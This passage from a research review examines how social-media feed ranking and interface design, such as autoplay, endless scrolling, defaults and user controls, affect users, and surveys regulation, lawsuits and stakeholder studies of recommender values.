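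The experiment cannot show whether Elon Musk intended the tilt towards conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. Conservative posts could have gained from users' own clicks, the weights, the selection of posts by strangers or, if conservatives were likelier to subscribe, the boost for paying subscribers. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

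### Re-ranking particular kinds of posts

Researchers can use a browser extension to run a narrower test, moving one kind of post and leaving the rest of the feed alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X in the summer of 2024 and described the study in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

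When a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

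After three days with their ordinary feeds, people in one experiment had these posts moved far down for a week, while people in the other had extra ones inserted. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study:

| | Hostile posts reduced | Hostile posts increased |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
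| Anger while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The changes in warmth were small, about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, though Piccardi and colleagues compare them to about three years of the rise in American polarisation. They are also uncertain: the confidence interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards. The researchers detected no effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

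The experiment shows that seeing more of these posts makes people colder towards the other party, but not that X's algorithm adds such posts, because both groups started from the feed X had already chosen. The researchers found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Milli and colleagues' audit gives better evidence on whether the algorithm adds hostile posts, since it found more hostility in Twitter's ranked feed than in the chronological one.

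### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Most experiments test one alternative at a time. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They held a competition for ideas, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension changed the desktop feeds of people randomly assigned to one of the five methods:

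| Method | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not clear of chance |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which, for example, liberals take a typically conservative view | Not clear of chance |
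| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not clear of chance |
| Add News | Adds news on topics that interest the user, from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five methods, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own.

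Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds a day on X. If X aimed to keep people on the site, its ranking could have been better at this, and some changes that reduce polarisation might even have helped. In the terms used for multistakeholder evaluation, X's feed was not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that it could have been improved on one goal without getting worse on another.

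Users' reported experience became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest for Add News, which was also one of the two methods that clearly reduced polarisation. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news may upset people and that new posts may displace ones they value. A company considering Add News would have to decide whether a small reduction in hostility between parties justifies making the feed slightly less pleasant. Add News was originally meant to inform people about current events, but those who saw the extra news knew no more about them.

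With 9,386 participants, this is the largest of the extension experiments, but its evidence for lower polarisation is not strong. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed. If nothing had changed and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual test of significance. The overall fall in polarisation passed that test narrowly, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. However, the estimates for all five methods pointed in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size.

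### YouTube and automated accounts

Researchers can also audit a recommender without human participants, by writing a program that opens new YouTube accounts, plays a set list of videos on each one and records what the site recommends. Suppose one account plays twenty conservative news videos and another plays twenty gardening videos, and both then follow the first recommendation fifty times. The accounts differ only in what they have watched, so if the difference in their recommendations persists over many runs, it must come from YouTube's response to that history.

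The method's weakness is that people don't use YouTube this way. Ana gets bored, searches for something else, subscribes to channels and arrives through links on other sites. Researchers can use an automated account to show that a path exists from ordinary videos to extreme ones, but they need records of what real people watch to find out how many follow it.

This distinction matters in the long dispute over whether YouTube leads people down "rabbit holes" to extreme political videos. According to Milli and colleagues, researchers often suspected the recommender, but later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what they already agree with. Stray and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which short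 exposure to filter-bubble recommendations on YouTube had limited effects on polarisation.

These findings weaken the claim that the recommender draws in people who were not looking for such videos. They do not rule out its influence, because some people may have first found a channel through a recommendation and then subscribed, just as users of X found and then followed activists.

### Why the results differ

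The experiments with real users seem to conflict, but they changed different things and measured different outcomes:

| Study | Platform and period | Change | Effect on political views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm on | More conservative views on policy and news, but no change in polarisation |
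| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five new ranking methods | Gap between the parties about 1.5 degrees smaller |

Both experiments that switched an algorithm off found no effect. Only the study of X also tested switching the algorithm on, and it did find an effect. Gauthier and colleagues say other platforms need similar tests. Until researchers run them, nobody can say whether switching Facebook's algorithm on would have changed people's views in 2020.

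The choice of outcome explains more of the disagreement. Neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found that replacing one whole feed with another changed affective polarisation. People's feelings about parties may be harder to shift than their opinions about a current court case. Those feelings did shift by a degree or two when researchers targeted hostile posts directly. A chronological feed also contains hostile posts, and replacing the whole feed changes many other things, such as the amount of news and entertainment. The effects of these changes may cancel out.

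None of these methods can trace an effect on people to a single weight. An outside researcher who suspected that X's reply weight caused hostility would want to change only that weight. An extension cannot do this, because it receives posts that X has already selected and ordered. X's engineers could run that test, but they would learn only what the weight does, not why someone chose it.

### How ranking changes what people post

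As in company A/B tests, both groups in all these experiments read posts by the same authors. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research has focused too much on whether a feed changes its readers. Ranking also rewards some messages over others, so people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. Models of competition between creators predict this response.

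In an invented example, 20 of every 100 posts are angry before a platform starts to rank by engagement. The new ranking shows each angry post twice as often as a calm one. Authors notice, and after a few years 40 of every 100 posts are angry. Researchers then run an experiment:

| Feed | Share of angry posts that people see |
|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 57% |
| Chronological feed during the experiment | 40% |
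| Chronological feed if the platform had never ranked posts | 20% |

The experiment shows a difference of 17 percentage points, less than the full ranking effect of 37 points, because people in the chronological group still read posts written for the ranked feed.

Clementson uses this argument to explain how mixed results about persuasion can coexist with serious risks to the wider supply of information. The logic is sound, so a null result from an experiment on individual readers doesn't settle whether ranking is harmful. But a researcher who believed that ranking had a large effect on authors could keep that belief whatever such experiments found, so the claim needs its own evidence.

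Stray and colleagues expect their ranking methods to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because journalists and politicians would adapt to the new ranking and less polarised users would share less polarising posts. This prediction is reasonable, but their experiment could not test it. People who post might also learn to imitate compassion and reasoning without becoming less hostile.

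Researchers could use X's published weights to look for such effects. For example, they could check whether authors began asking readers to copy links after news spread of how many points a copied link earned. They could compare each author's posts on X with their posts on another platform, to allow for events that affected both. A change that appeared only on X soon after the news would be good evidence that authors were responding to the formula.

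## Studies of interfaces: defaults, scrolling, autoplay and user controls

Most of the experiments described so far changed which posts people saw, or in what order. A company can also steer people by changing the interface while leaving the ranking alone. The interface makes some actions easier than others, and it determines which actions the company can record.

### A swipe feed and a page of titles

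Suppose a service has two videos for Ana, a cookery lesson that starts slowly and a clip of a street fight. One version of the app fills the screen with a single video, which plays until she swipes to the next. Another version shows her a page of titles and plays nothing until she picks one.

| | Swipe feed | Page of titles |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana does | Swipes past the lesson after 4 seconds and the fight after 12 | Opens the lesson, watches for 10 minutes and ignores the fight |
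| What the company records | 4 seconds and 12 seconds | One click and 600 seconds for the lesson, nothing for the fight |
| What a model learns from it | Ana prefers fights | Ana prefers cookery |

Ana's tastes are the same in both columns. A model trained on the swipe feed will show her more fights, so the next batch of records will contain more seconds of fights and fewer of cookery. The company could not learn from those records that she would have picked the cookery lesson from a list.

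The page of titles has faults too. It rewards misleading thumbnails, as YouTube found when it ranked videos by clicks. When Ana doesn't click a title, the data also don't show whether she ignored it or never noticed it. In a swipe feed, she responds to every video, even if only by swiping past it.

Many services combine the two designs, with a home page for choosing a video and further recommendations beside the video that is playing. *WatchLens* (2026) kept the home page, the stock of videos and the interface the same, and changed only how the software chose the recommendations beside each video. When the software chose them by similarity, people stayed longer, and their total watch time changed most. The study also recorded whether a person leaving a video went on to another, returned to the home page or closed the app. A swipe-only feed has no home page, so users have no way to show that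 they want to stop and choose a video.

### Autoplay on Netflix

By default, Netflix starts the next episode five seconds after one ends unless the viewer does something. Viewers can turn autoplay off only in their account settings in a web browser, although most watch on a television. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measured the effect of autoplay on 76 regular viewers in the United States, none of whom had turned it off before. In the summer of 2023, a randomly chosen half turned it off for 10 to 17 days. The study did not need Netflix's help because a browser extension checked the setting and participants used their legal right to request their viewing records, which they passed on to the researchers.

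| Measure | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|
| Viewing per day | 21 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Pause between videos in a session | 24 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | No clear change |

These are large effects for people who had been watching about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix. The group without autoplay increased its viewing by less, so its viewing did not fall from 50 minutes to 29. The estimates are also less certain than they look. The researchers judged them against 164 earlier periods from the same people, but those periods overlapped, and only about sixteen separate ones would fit into six months.

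Netflix records what plays, whether or not anyone is watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, so some of the 21 minutes may not have been watched. If Ana falls asleep during one episode, autoplay can add three more to her history, and a recommender trained on completed views would count those three as successes. Trailers and other promotional clips, many of which start by themselves, made up 46% of all playbacks in participants' earlier records but less than 2% of the time. Counting every playback equally would therefore give these clips almost as much weight as the films and episodes people chose.

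Before the experiment, 95% of participants said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Yet 62% disagreed that they liked videos to play automatically, though all of them had autoplay on. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned it off planned to turn it back on, often because they did not want to reach for the remote control. About a third planned to keep it off, including one who had noticed that pressing a button for each episode made the episodes easy to count.

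The experiment is good evidence that autoplay lengthens viewing, at least for a couple of weeks. It is harder to say whether the extra viewing was bad for people. Many of them wanted the feature back, but they answered before they knew how much it had affected them. The experiment also shows why a company should not treat an unchanged setting as a preference.

### Interrupting endless scrolling

Outside researchers cannot rebuild TikTok with pages that end, but they can interrupt people who scroll for a long time. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, gave 104 people an Android app that watched for endless scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts for seven days. After 15 minutes of scrolling, the app picked one of three interruptions at random:

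- a pop-up that suggested a break
- a picture that became harder and harder to see
- a phone that vibrated more and more

The last two grew stronger over about three and a half minutes. The researchers measured how soon people stopped and asked them afterwards how useful, annoying or controlling the interruption had felt.

The pop-up stopped people fastest, but those who did not stop at once soon came to rate it poorly. Ratings of the fading picture fell less, although people took longer to stop. A designer therefore has to choose between less scrolling and a less irritating app. The best choice also depends on how impulsive the user is. People with low impulsivity found the three methods about equally effective, while highly impulsive people did best with the plain pop-up.

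The experiment compared the interruptions with one another, so it does not show how much time endless scrolling adds. Meinhardt and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Lee and colleagues, who disabled endless scrolling and similar features and found 21% less distraction. Meinhardt and colleagues also cite a study in which people had to interact with each post before scrolling on. These participants paid more attention to individual posts but found the repetition frustrating.

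### Defaults

Far more of Meta's users had like counts hidden when that was the default (35%) than when they had to hide the counts themselves (0.72%). If the two groups were alike, we can divide Meta's users into three:

| Users | Share |
|---|---|
| Hide the counts even if Meta shows them | 0.72% |
| Show the counts even if Meta hides them | 65% |
| Keep whatever Meta chose | About 34% |

Most people who disliked the default used the control to change it, but about a third kept the default Meta had chosen. Some of them may not have cared, and others may not have known they had a choice.

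Interface changes can have little effect on how users feel. Cunningham and colleagues report an internal Instagram study in which hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being.

Most platforms at a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues said that at most a few percent of their users touch any ranking control apart from the follow button. Research at Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. Young people told Meta in surveys that changing their notification settings was "overwhelming". One platform increased participation as much as tenfold through design changes such as prompts and more visible buttons, but a tenfold increase from 1% of users would still leave 90% with the default.

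About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X were already using the chronological feed when the experiment began. The share may be lower across X as a whole, because the participants were active users, but the result suggests that a chronological feed offered as an option can attract more than 1% of users.

### Do the buttons work?

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in 2022 with about 22,700 volunteers. Its browser extension added a button for rejecting a video. For some volunteers the button sent nothing to YouTube, and for the others it sent one of YouTube's own forms of feedback. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube went on to recommend similar videos. Compared with the button that did nothing, the reductions were:

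| Feedback sent to YouTube | Fewer unwanted recommendations |
|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |

YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not block whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That aim is reasonable, but many people would expect something else from a button marked "not interested". The dispute is partly about what a rejection means. If Ana rejects a video about a football match, she may be tired of football, of that team or only of that presenter. Mozilla had to decide which later videos counted as similar, and YouTube has to decide the same thing each time somebody presses the button.

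Stray and colleagues cite research by Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) finding that controls with no effect could increase people's satisfaction, and a study by Loecherbach and colleagues (2021) finding that people could fail to notice even large effects of working controls. A company that judges a control by asking users whether they like it could therefore keep one that does nothing or drop a useful one, so it also has to check what the control does to the feed.

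A control that few people press can still improve the feed for others, because engineers can use the presses to predict what they would dislike. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it predicted dislikes from signals such as clicks on the small "X" on each post, and ranked posts by those predictions, people rated posts as more worth their time (up 3.3%) and more likely to lead to useful political discussions (up 4.3%). Views of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

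If Ana's button press can also affect what Ben sees, people have a reason to press strategically, for instance by reporting posts from the other political side. Some platforms therefore limit how much such signals count, so a person who reports a post in good faith may have less effect than she expects.

### Asking for a feed in plain words

Fixed buttons cannot express most of what people want from a feed. A request such as "more gardening, but nothing about lawns, and no politics in the morning" would need many separate switches. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook began offering a chatbot for such requests on 13 October 2026. Users can see which topics the system has inferred they like, add or remove topics, and describe what they want in their own words. The control covers the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. If a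 user marks a post "interested" or "not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it.

Facebook says that recommendations will update in real time. An outside researcher could check this with Mozilla's method, by having some people ask for less of a topic, having others ask for nothing, and counting the posts on that topic in both groups' feeds for several weeks. The researcher could also count posts that merely resemble the topic and check whether the effect fades as new viewing data arrives. Suppose Ana asks for no more celebrity gossip and then pauses over a gossip video for 20 seconds. Facebook has to decide whether her request or her pause gets more weight in the ranking, and users can't see that weighting in the chat window.

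Getting people to use these controls may be harder than building them. Participants in the 2024 workshop foresaw such controls, but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. Facebook's follow-up questions may help, because users see them just after showing an opinion.

### Rules in Europe

In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok's "addictive design" breaks that law. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender as features of that design. According to the Commission, TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users and disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long children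 spend on it at night.

The Commission also criticised TikTok's remedies, saying that users can easily dismiss its time-management tools and that parental controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission suggested that TikTok disable endless scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

*Just One More Video…* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on Verfassungsblog, quotes TikTok calling the findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". If the Commission confirms its view and TikTok does not do enough, a fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance.

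The Commission had access to TikTok's internal data, which few researchers have, but it had not published its full findings when the analysis appeared in March. Outsiders therefore could not check how well the data supported the claim that TikTok shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode". The law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, so TikTok could break it by assessing a risk badly, even if researchers still disagree about the size of the harm.

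For children, the Commission had already favoured default settings over advice. Its July 2025 guidelines say that platforms should turn off autoplay and push notifications by default for minors, and should not expose them to endless scrolling designed mainly for engagement.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives adults a choice by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling (the automated use of personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour). This version need not be chronological. A video service could, for example, show everyone in a country the same popular videos. Article 38 also does not require this version to be the default. If Europeans behave like Twitter's users in 2022, most will stay with the personalised feed, whether or not they would have chosen it.

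### Australia's proposal

In September 2026 the Australian government proposed to reverse that default by giving people a ranked feed only if they asked for one. *Fed gov targets social media algorithms* (iTnews) describes the plan as "user-choice rules". Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, notes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they have such a feed.

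Experiments support the companies' claim that chronological feeds reduce engagement, but people who scroll less are not necessarily worse off. Hutchinson suggests that less scrolling might benefit society.

A chronological default would still favour accounts that post often, and people would keep following the accounts they had found through the ranked feed. If Australia adopts the plan, though, researchers could see what share of people ask for the ranked feed when the default is chronological. Combined with the share who leave the ranked feed when it is the default, this would show how many people keep whichever default they are given, as in the calculation for like counts.

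### Lawsuits over design in the United States

American law protects platforms from most claims about what their users post, so people who sue them have turned to the design of the apps. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the case of a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner welcoming this verdict and one in New Mexico the day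 before.

A jury in such a case decides whether a company was careless and whether this contributed to one person's injury, not how autoplay affects people on average. Scientific American describes the wider research as mixed, with some studies likening social media's effect to that of gambling and others finding higher well-being among young people who use it in moderation than among non-users.

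Few other cases have produced a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta in July, days before the trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In October Meta settled another case due for trial in November, while Snap remained a defendant (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*).

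The largest settlement came on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland. Meta agreed with the attorneys general of most American states to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers and to pay up to $17.1 billion. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement is therefore not evidence that its designs caused harm, though it does show which changes the states thought worth bargaining for. The main ones appear in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta* and in a summary by EPIC, an American privacy group:

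| Change for teenagers | If nobody touches the settings |
|---|---|
| Limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | Applies, and only a parent can raise it |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Applies |
| Hidden like counts | Applies |
| Chronological feed without personalisation | Does not apply |
| Autoplay turned off | Does not apply |

Teenagers will see prompts that offer the last two options, and parents can make either the default. The evidence on defaults suggests that the first three changes will reach far more teenagers than these two. The states obtained firm limits on how long teenagers can use the apps, but the personalised feed and autoplay will stay on unless a family turns them off.

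About $5 billion of the money depends on whether other large companies adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Meta argues that teenagers move easily between apps. If they do, a study of Facebook and Instagram alone could show a large fall in use even though teenagers spent just as long on their phones.

### Control and responsibility

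Meta's chief legal officer said the settlement would "empower parents", as OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reported. Six months earlier, the Commission had objected to TikTok's parental controls because they give parents more work. Meta and the Commission both appealed to the interests of families but disagreed about who should have to act.

There is a good case for giving people more control. Viewers in the Netflix experiment wanted different things, and no single setting would have suited them all. A rule can also protect one person while harming another. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a workplace study in which software that blocked distractions helped people with low self-control to focus but stressed those with high self-control. Some critics of the Meta settlement also object on constitutional grounds. They believe courts would have struck down some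 of its terms if a law had imposed them (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

But user controls are hardest to use for the people with the least self-control. If Ana can't stop scrolling at midnight, a pop-up that she can dismiss with a tap lets her decide on impulse. If she sets a limit in the morning, she decides deliberately, before the temptation arrives. That limit respects her wishes better than a dismissible reminder or a fixed limit she never agreed to, provided that the app makes it easy to set and hard to override on impulse.

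Even a user's deliberate request may not settle what a company should do. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer an eating disorder should show a user the dieting videos she asks for, if research indicates that they harm people like her. Showing them would help to harm her, but refusing would override her stated preference because of a guess about her health, and the guess itself intrudes on her privacy. A settings page cannot resolve this conflict, and the company remains responsible for what it does with the guess.

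Companies shift responsibility onto users when they choose a default that serves the business, offer an opt-out that few people find, and then treat everyone who keeps the default as having consented. In the figures on like counts, about a third of people would have kept either setting if it had been the default, so keeping a default doesn't establish consent. A company could instead ask new users to choose before either option is switched on, although the order and wording of the question would still influence some of them.

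Personal controls also don't change how the ranked feed affects Ana through other people, such as authors who write for it and neighbours who read it.

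## Interviews, surveys and joint design: whose values are asked for

A settings page lets people choose only among options that designers have built. Researchers can also ask people what they want from a recommender, or ask its engineers what they are trying to achieve. The answers are direct evidence of what people say they value, but not of whether the system does what they want.

### Users and engineers of one platform

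Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners of a Chinese platform on which people order meals and find other local services. The practitioners were six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects. The study followed value-sensitive design, a method for finding out what matters to the people a technology affects. The researchers took a first list of values from earlier research, revised it in two discussion groups and shortened it after the interviews. Five values remained:

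| Value | What practitioners did | What users said |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation quality | Put accuracy first and measured it by clicks and purchases | Many wanted more that was new to them, and judged quality by experience |
| Privacy | Used data with permission and removed identifying details | Some also disliked data sharing between companies and guesses about their lives |
| Transparency | Added a short reason to each recommendation | Many had not noticed the reasons or found them vague |
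| Fairness | Tried to give similar shops similar exposure | They worried about paying more than other customers, and about shops buying a high place |
| Trustworthiness | Checked shops and filtered out fake reviews | A few bad items or suspicious reviews could destroy their trust |

Engineers and users cared about the same things, but engineers judged them by averages and users by the particular recommendations they remembered. Suppose 49 of 50 suggestions suit Ana and the other is a restaurant that once gave her food poisoning. An engineer would see a success rate of 98%, but Ana might stop trusting the list.

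A measure meant to help one group could also look suspicious to another. Engineers gave little-known shops extra exposure because popular ones would otherwise get most of the recommendations. One user said that whenever he saw a new shop, he felt it must have paid a lot of money. He couldn't tell whether it had, because the platform gave only short reasons for its recommendations, such as "delicious".

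Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to different goals and measures, and partly to unequal power, since users have hardly any control over their data. Experience with other platforms also contributed. One user suspected this platform of charging people different prices, but said she had never seen it do so. The interviews are good evidence that users distrusted the platform, but not that it overcharged anyone.

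The researchers dropped control and autonomy from their list because interviewees gave them little attention. That may be reasonable for a lunch-ordering app, which several users described as low-stakes. People might care more about control over a news feed.

### A list of values for recommenders

Stray and colleagues included control and autonomy in their list of values for recommenders in general. They started from four earlier compilations: a survey of policy documents on AI ethics, a large BBC study of users, a set of well-being measures, and a process for ethical design from the engineering body IEEE. They then invited discussion of the combined list from people in the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of roughly 100 companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups.

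About 40 people responded. Of the 29 who identified themselves in a survey before the workshop, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities. Almost all participants were based in the United States. Stray and colleagues had expected this, so they added ideas from other traditions, including African philosophies that emphasise the bonds between people. After the workshop they collected every value participants had mentioned, then merged and edited the entries. The final list has more than 30 values under six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and societal values such as environmental sustainability.

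This is a good way to find values that a design team might forget. A team that measures only clicks and satisfaction could use the list to ask, for example, how its product affects workers. But the method cannot show how many users hold each value or which values matter most to them. A value could enter the draft because one person mentioned it, and the final list is deliberately unranked. Eight of the 22 authors worked for Meta, Google, Spotify or Adobe, so they knew how large recommenders work but also had employers with an interest in the subject.

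A company also cannot just count how many of the values its feed serves. Some values matter largely because they support others, as privacy supports autonomy, so a count would include some benefits twice. Other values conflict, and the paper's advice to engineers applies only once somebody has decided which value to favour.

### Public-service values at the BBC

Public broadcasters have less freedom to choose their values. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend* (2022) explains that the law requires them to serve public-interest values, including universality, independence and diversity, whereas private media companies mainly pursue revenue and market share. The BBC's charter requires it to inform, educate and entertain, and to serve all audiences with impartial, high-quality work, but such duties do not specify how a recommender should rank one programme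 against another.

By 2023 the BBC had data scientists, editors and product managers working on its recommenders together. A new recommender typically went through these steps:

1. Data scientists compared several models on stored data, looking at accuracy and at how much of the catalogue each model recommended.
2. All three groups discussed the trade-offs and chose a model.
3. Editors picked items likely to cause trouble, such as stories about politics, court cases or distressing events. They then scored the prototype's recommendations and added comments.
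4. Data scientists adjusted the model or wrote rules that blocked some items and raised or lowered others. The editors then scored it again.
5. The BBC released the recommender only after it had met a quality threshold for several weeks in a row.

The editors had real power because low scores could delay a release. They also knew things missing from the data, such as why a newsroom had given a story prominence, and they could judge combinations of items. Every article in the BBC's catalogue has already passed editorial checks, but five impartial articles about one party's scandals can still make an unbalanced list.

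The BBC lost much of its editors' judgement when it turned that judgement into numbers and rules. There was no agreed measure of impartiality or breadth, so the BBC made these values a threshold to pass instead of a goal to pursue. Once a recommender was running, the BBC still judged it mainly by click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click. Suppose two recommenders pass the editors' test. One gets clicks on 6% of its recommendations, and the other gets 5% but introduces people to more unfamiliar subjects. The first has the better click-through rate, and the second gets no credit for its extra breadth because both pass the threshold. The rules were also crude, since a rule that blocks an item in a sensitive context may also block it where it would do no harm.

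The staff also disagreed about what they wanted. Product managers wanted to give each person more of what they liked, while editors wanted a varied experience that audiences could share. One possible compromise was to use a separate algorithm for each aim. The choice was harder because the BBC had a duty to serve everyone, so it could not concentrate on the people who were easiest to please.

### A government contract in Flanders

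*Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025) compares the BBC with VRT, the public broadcaster of Flanders in Belgium, using interviews with 16 of their staff in 2024. British policy had no specific rules for the BBC's algorithms, whereas VRT's contract with the Flemish government required a recommender that broadens people's tastes.

VRT turned this into a "taste score", which rises as a person's viewing spreads across a fixed set of categories, mostly genres. Between September and December 2022, the score doubled among users who started with a low one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people selected for a low score are likely to move towards the average anyway, and editors were also choosing programmes by hand to broaden tastes. The score also misses some kinds of breadth, since a comedy, a drama and a documentary could all take the same political view.

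A market research adviser at VRT said the job would be much easier at a commercial company, which could just give people more of the same. The contract thus made VRT pursue an aim it might otherwise have dropped for the sake of viewing figures.

News organisations can also decide not to personalise. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations, including the BBC. Seven of the nine personalised their recommendations. Another had tried it for six months but removed it because it conflicted with the organisation's ethos. "Everybody gets the same treatment," an engineer there said. Other reasons for caution included concerns about user tracking and editorial control, and a lack of staff or money. One organisation used a ready-made recommender and added some rules of its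 own, so an outside supplier had made many of the choices.

### Designing measures for an archive

The BBC's editors judged recommendations, but people can also help decide what to measure. In *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025) tried this with Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters. In March 2025 they held five one-hour discussions, each with five experts. The groups represented archivists and librarians, organisations that supply the records, people who run the site, researchers and teachers who use it, and publishers who use the results.

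Most participants rejected popularity as a reason to recommend a charter. One said that a document nobody had looked at for 150 years might raise interesting research questions. They disagreed about whether to represent all collections equally or highlight the best documents, and about whether researchers should see only what they asked for or also be surprised. The researchers turned these discussions into eight proposed kinds of measure, two for each stage of a scholar's work:

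| Stage | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Whether a series of recommendations forms a coherent path; how recommendations are spread across collections |
| Interaction | Whether they adapt to the user's changing needs; whether user controls improve them |
| Integration | Relevance, allowing for poor catalogue records; help in finding links between documents |
| Impact | Whether recommended documents appear in later research; how well the system serves every group |

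Clicks would capture little of a charter's usefulness, which may become clear only when a scholar cites it years later. The measures still need targets. Suppose one archive has put 9,000 charters online and another only 1,000, because earlier scholars cared more about the first. If recommendations match the collection's proportions, the second archive gets 10% of them, which preserves the old bias. Equal shares would give it 50%, and each of its charters would appear nine times as often as one from the first archive. Nobody had yet tested the proposals in a working system.

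### Do people see the same values in a post?

People who agree that a value should be promoted may still disagree about which posts express it. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X for 19 values, including caring, achievement and tradition. After training and a short test, each person rated 30 posts on a scale from 0 to 6.

The researchers compared how pairs of people ranked the 19 values in the same post. The average score was only 0.201, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a post warning of a solar storm, one reader saw concern for others and another saw humility before nature. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

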